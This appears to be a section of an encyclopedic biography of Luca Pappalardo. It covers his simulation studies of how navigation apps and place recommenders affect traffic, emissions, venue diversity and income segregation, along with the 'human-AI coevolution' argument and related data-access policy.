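Pappalardo returned to match results in *Identifying the elements of a soccer match's performance with machine learning* (2026), written with Carlo Blundo, Mimmo Parente and Luca Rizzuti. They used a team's actions during a match to work out whether it had won, drawn or lost, not to forecast future matches. A neural network did better than three other models and improved the detection of draws, which Pappalardo and Cintia had found difficult in 2017. In a repeat of the analysis at five-minute intervals, accuracy was highest early in the match and then fell, possibly because most matches are still level in the opening minutes, which makes "draw" an easy answer.

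Besides the TEDx talk and his television appearance, Pappalardo has discussed football data with Cintia on Radio Aula 40 and on *Zona Cesarini*, a sports programme on the national station Rai Radio 1.

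## How did he come to study the effects of AI on society?

Pappalardo came to this subject by studying traffic. In models of movement such as EPR, people decide for themselves where to go, but many drivers now follow a route from an app, and many diners choose from a ranked list on their phones. Since the early 2020s, he and his colleagues have simulated how a city changes when large numbers of people follow such recommendations. This work led to a broader argument about how people and AI systems change each other, and he now has an Italian grant of €1.4 million to pursue it.

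### Navigation apps

A navigation app looks for the best route for one driver. In *Navigation services and urban sustainability*, Nanni and Pappalardo (2023) argued that the combined effect of many such choices can be harmful because drivers share the same roads. In their simulations, adding some randomness to the suggested routes helped reduce the effect on emissions.

Giuliano Cornacchia of ISTI-CNR, working with Pedreschi, Nanni and Pappalardo, tested real navigation apps in simulations of the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They reported the results in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026.

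The researchers estimated how many people drive between different parts of each city from the GPS records of 2–5% of registered vehicles. They then requested routes for these trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and ran the trips in SUMO, a traffic simulator that models queues at lights and congestion. Each simulation tested one app, and the share of vehicles following it ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The other drivers took the fastest route according to SUMO, with random errors in the travel times to imitate people's imperfect knowledge of the roads.

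Route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses, rose by at most about 1% when few drivers used an app. It fell as more drivers used one, and emissions shifted to highways and main roads, which make up only about 6% of the network.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of emissions on major roads, no adoption | Share of emissions on major roads, full adoption |
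|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

The effect on total emissions was more mixed. In light traffic, the apps mostly reduced CO₂ per vehicle, by up to 11% in Milan. In heavy traffic, the benefit often peaked before everyone used an app. In Florence, it peaked when 70–80% of drivers used one. In Rome, as more drivers used the apps, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level with no app, by up to 9% with Bing Maps. But in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. TomTom's "eco" setting, which takes fuel use into account, followed the same general pattern.

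The researchers think the difference between cities depends on where the apps send people. In Florence, the apps moved traffic to a main road with spare capacity, while in Rome they added cars to roads that were already busy. An experiment on an artificial street grid supports this. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling even as route diversity fell, but when two streams of traffic crossed, emissions stopped improving. Fewer routes are therefore harmful only when drivers get in each other's way.

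The fall in route diversity depends partly on the comparison drivers, whose routes the researchers randomised. Replacing randomised routes with an app's more uniform ones was likely to reduce variety. The results held at three levels of randomness, but a comparison with the routes real drivers take without an app would be a stronger test.

### The argument of "Human-AI coevolution"

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user may want, such as a post, a product or a place, and suggests it. Pedreschi and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include navigation apps and chatbots. Most recommenders are trained on users' choices, and their suggestions then shape later choices, which creates a feedback loop. The navigation study did not include this loop, because the apps' advice did not change in response to the traffic it caused.

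Pedreschi and his co-authors call this mutual influence human-AI coevolution. Their paper, "Human-AI Coevolution", appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Pappalardo is one of its three corresponding authors, with Pedreschi and Ferragina.

The authors accept that people have always influenced each other's choices, as librarians, friends or advertisers. They argue that AI recommenders differ because they are on almost every online platform, draw on detailed records of each user, and can retrain quickly with little human oversight.

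Their main concern is that suggestions can be good for each person and bad for everyone together. In an invented example, 100 drivers can choose between a side road that always takes 18 minutes and a main road that takes 10 minutes plus 6 seconds for every car on it. If an app always sends people to the quicker road, the main road fills up until it has 80 cars and also takes 18 minutes, so it saves nobody any time. If only 40 drivers took the main road, their trip would take 14 minutes and the average for all 100 would be 16.4 minutes. An app would struggle to arrange this, because the other 60 would have to accept a slower route than the one they could see on the map.

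One example in the paper is Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers from congested highways through its narrow streets that residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

The feedback loop can also distort the data a system relies on. The authors describe a simulation by Danielle Ensign and others of software that sends police to the district with the most recorded crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, their reports go into the data, and the software sends them back. The recorded pattern of crime drifts away from the real one, even though nobody has changed the software's goal.

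In the preprint, Pedreschi and his co-authors call for a new field called "Coevolution AI". AI researchers tend to study a machine on its own, while complexity scientists study networks of people and have only begun to account for the algorithms that now guide them. The new field would combine both approaches, with help from the social sciences, to measure how people's behaviour changes each time a system retrains. The preprint mostly proposes research rather than reporting findings. They write that researchers still need to work out whether recommenders make harmful social patterns worse or reduce them.

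### A simulation of place recommendations

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, put the feedback loop into a simulation of a city. They used check-ins from Foursquare, an app on which people record the places they visit, made in New York between April 2012 and February 2013. After cleaning, the data had 166,306 visits by 1,083 people to 23,459 places. The researchers trained each recommender on the first 210 days and then simulated the remaining 94 as follows:

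1. The simulation takes the type of place a person really went to next, such as a restaurant, but not the place itself.
2. The person follows the recommender with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, which ranges from 0% to 100%.
3. If they follow it, the recommender ranks places of that type within a realistic distance, and the person picks one near the top.
4. If they don't, a version of the EPR model makes the choice. The chance of trying somewhere new is 0.6 × *S*^(−0.21), where *S* is the number of places they already know, so it is about 37% for someone who knows ten places and 23% for someone who knows a hundred.
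5. Every week, the recommender retrains on all the visits so far, including the simulated ones.

The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when visits are spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one place. Four cafés with 10 visits each would score 0, while four with 37, 1, 1 and 1 visits would score about 0.68.

With all the recommenders, individuals spread their visits more evenly as adoption rose. MultiVAE, a neural network, had the strongest effect, lowering the average individual score from about 0.2 to 0.09. But it also concentrated the city's visits on fewer places, raising the collective score by about 47%, to 0.70. ItemKNN, a simpler method that suggests places that share visitors with a person's usual ones, lowered the collective score by about 7%. The results for Tokyo were similar.

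Individual variety can rise while collective variety falls, because people start going to the same new places. If ten friends each go only to their own favourite café, and an app persuades them all to split their time between the three most famous of the ten, each friend has more variety but seven cafés lose their customers. In the New York simulation with MultiVAE, the most popular tenth of places received 57% of people's first visits to somewhere new. In the training data, the same places had 33% of all pairings of a person with a place. These figures are not quite comparable, since people may favour popular places when they try somewhere new even without an app.

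The gain in individual variety also depends on how people would behave on their own. In the EPR model, people return most often to their favourites, so almost any list of alternatives will even out their visits. Mauro and his co-authors describe the study as a what-if analysis and offer its results as conjectures for others to test on real platforms.

### How far can the simulations be trusted?

Much of Pappalardo's evidence on AI comes from simulations, and the main objection to these is that their results may only reflect their assumptions. He examined this problem in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which covers 144 articles on social media, online shopping, city services and generative AI. Two of the researchers independently read each article and classified its methods and findings.

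They found problems with every method. Researchers can repeat a simulation exactly and change one thing at a time, but heavy assumptions may hide effects that nobody thought to include. Data from real platforms show what people did, but often can't show whether the recommender caused it. Controlled experiments are better at establishing causes, but they can mislead because the comparison group isn't isolated. For example, a driver without a routing app still sits in the traffic that app users create. Such experiments also need access to a platform's users, which outsiders rarely have. Companies can run them, and in a paper for *Nature Cities*, Google Research has described experiments with a routing app to relieve congestion.

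Real experiments don't always match the simulations. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026), which Pappalardo co-wrote, cites a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse of the New York pattern, with less variety for each listener and more across all listeners.

### More realistic models

One response is to improve the assumptions. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Gabriele Barlacchi, Margherita Lalli, Ferragina, Giannotti, Pedreschi and Pappalardo objected that many earlier simulations used ratings, never retrained the recommender or tested only a few algorithms. They instead used records of what people bought on Amazon and played on the music site Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retrained them every month and simulated two years. Users who ignored the recommender chose from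 a mix of generally popular items, their own past favourites and things they had never tried.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, this effect was small, but purchases became more concentrated on popular products. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In an example from the paper, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

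The researchers then followed each simulation over time and found that individual variety fell month after month, with all the recommenders and on both platforms. They concluded that the apparent gain in individual variety came from comparing adoption rates only at the end of the simulations.

That conclusion seems too strong. Variety fell at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. Some of the fall may come from the measure itself. Someone with few purchases has often bought most things once, which counts as perfectly even, and favourites stand out only as purchases add up. On Last.fm, heavy users of recommendations still listened more evenly than non-users after two years. The study does show that a single measurement at the end can hide a steady decline.

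Weng and colleagues made the city simulation more realistic. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas from GPS data and simulated three years of restaurant visits. Unlike in the New York study, restaurants could fill up. The researchers also measured how much each person mixes with other income groups. They calculated what share of the person's exposure was to each of four equal income groups, added up how far each share was from a quarter, and multiplied the total by two-thirds. The score is 0 for someone who mixes equally with all four groups and 1 for someone who meets only one. Someone with half their exposure to one group and the rest split evenly would score 0.33.

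| Algorithm (Boston) | Suggests | Accuracy | Segregation | Restaurants unvisited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | A person's own regular places | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| ItemKNN | Places with similar visitors | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| UserKNN | Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Markov | Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |

In the real Boston data, segregation was 0.291. The most accurate algorithm raised segregation the most in all four areas, by 15–21%. It predicts well because people tend to return to familiar places, and its suggestions then keep them going to those places. Companies that choose an algorithm by how well it predicts past visits would pick this one. ItemKNN was almost as accurate and left far fewer restaurants without visits.

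Retraining caused more than half of the loss of restaurants in every area. Once a place goes four months without a visit, it drops out of the training data and the recommender stops suggesting it. In Boston, moving less popular places up the list cut the number of unvisited restaurants by 54–75% and reduced accuracy by no more than 15%. This reordering also reduced segregation with three of the four algorithms.

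These figures probably overstate what a real app would do. In the main simulations, everyone follows the recommender on every restaurant trip. When the researchers relaxed this assumption in Boston, fewer places lost their visitors. A restaurant also counts as "unvisited" if none of the simulated residents went there, so it could still have other customers.

### Current programme and views on policy

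Two grants have supported this work. The first, URBAI ("Urban Artificial Intelligence"), is an Italian project with EU recovery money that supported both the navigation study and the coevolution paper. The second is a Consolidator grant from the Italian Science Fund, awarded in November 2025. The funding list from MUR, Italy's ministry of universities and research, gives its title as "City-AI Coevolution" and its amount as €1,400,191. It is one of two Consolidator grants in computer science on the list. CNR's list of its own winners, *Fondo Italiano per la Scienza 2024*, confirms the title and places the project at ISTI-CNR. The new grant has already supported the study of US restaurants and the final version of the navigation paper.

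Pappalardo also wants outside researchers to have better access to platforms' data. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that studying the feedback loop properly requires a record over time of what a platform suggested, how users responded and how the system then retrained. Most available data cover only the users' choices.

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act may help. It requires very large platforms, including Google Maps, to assess the risks they pose to society, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request data. The detailed rules came out only in July 2025. Mauro and colleagues wrote that year that no outside researchers had yet been able to study the platforms' effects by experiment.

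The PhD course that Pappalardo and Pedreschi taught in April 2026 trained students to use this law. Two of the ten lessons covered data requests, and Alistair Knott, a co-author of the coevolution paper, gave one of them. For the optional exam, students designed a study of an AI system's effects and drafted a request for the data the study would need.

To run a controlled experiment, outsiders would need both data and a way to change what some users see. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms offer interfaces that let researchers adjust a recommender and set up comparison groups. They also want governments to encourage evaluation of the platforms' social effects by the platforms themselves, much as companies already evaluate pollution and the side effects of drugs.

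Their most political proposal is to spread control of "the means of recommendation", a phrase they adapt from Marx, among many smaller companies. They argue that a few large firms now design recommenders for profit and have little reason to consider the common good. More competition could make the market fairer, but it might not reduce congestion. Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated drivers using a mix of navigation apps and got similar results, because competing apps tend to send people the same way.
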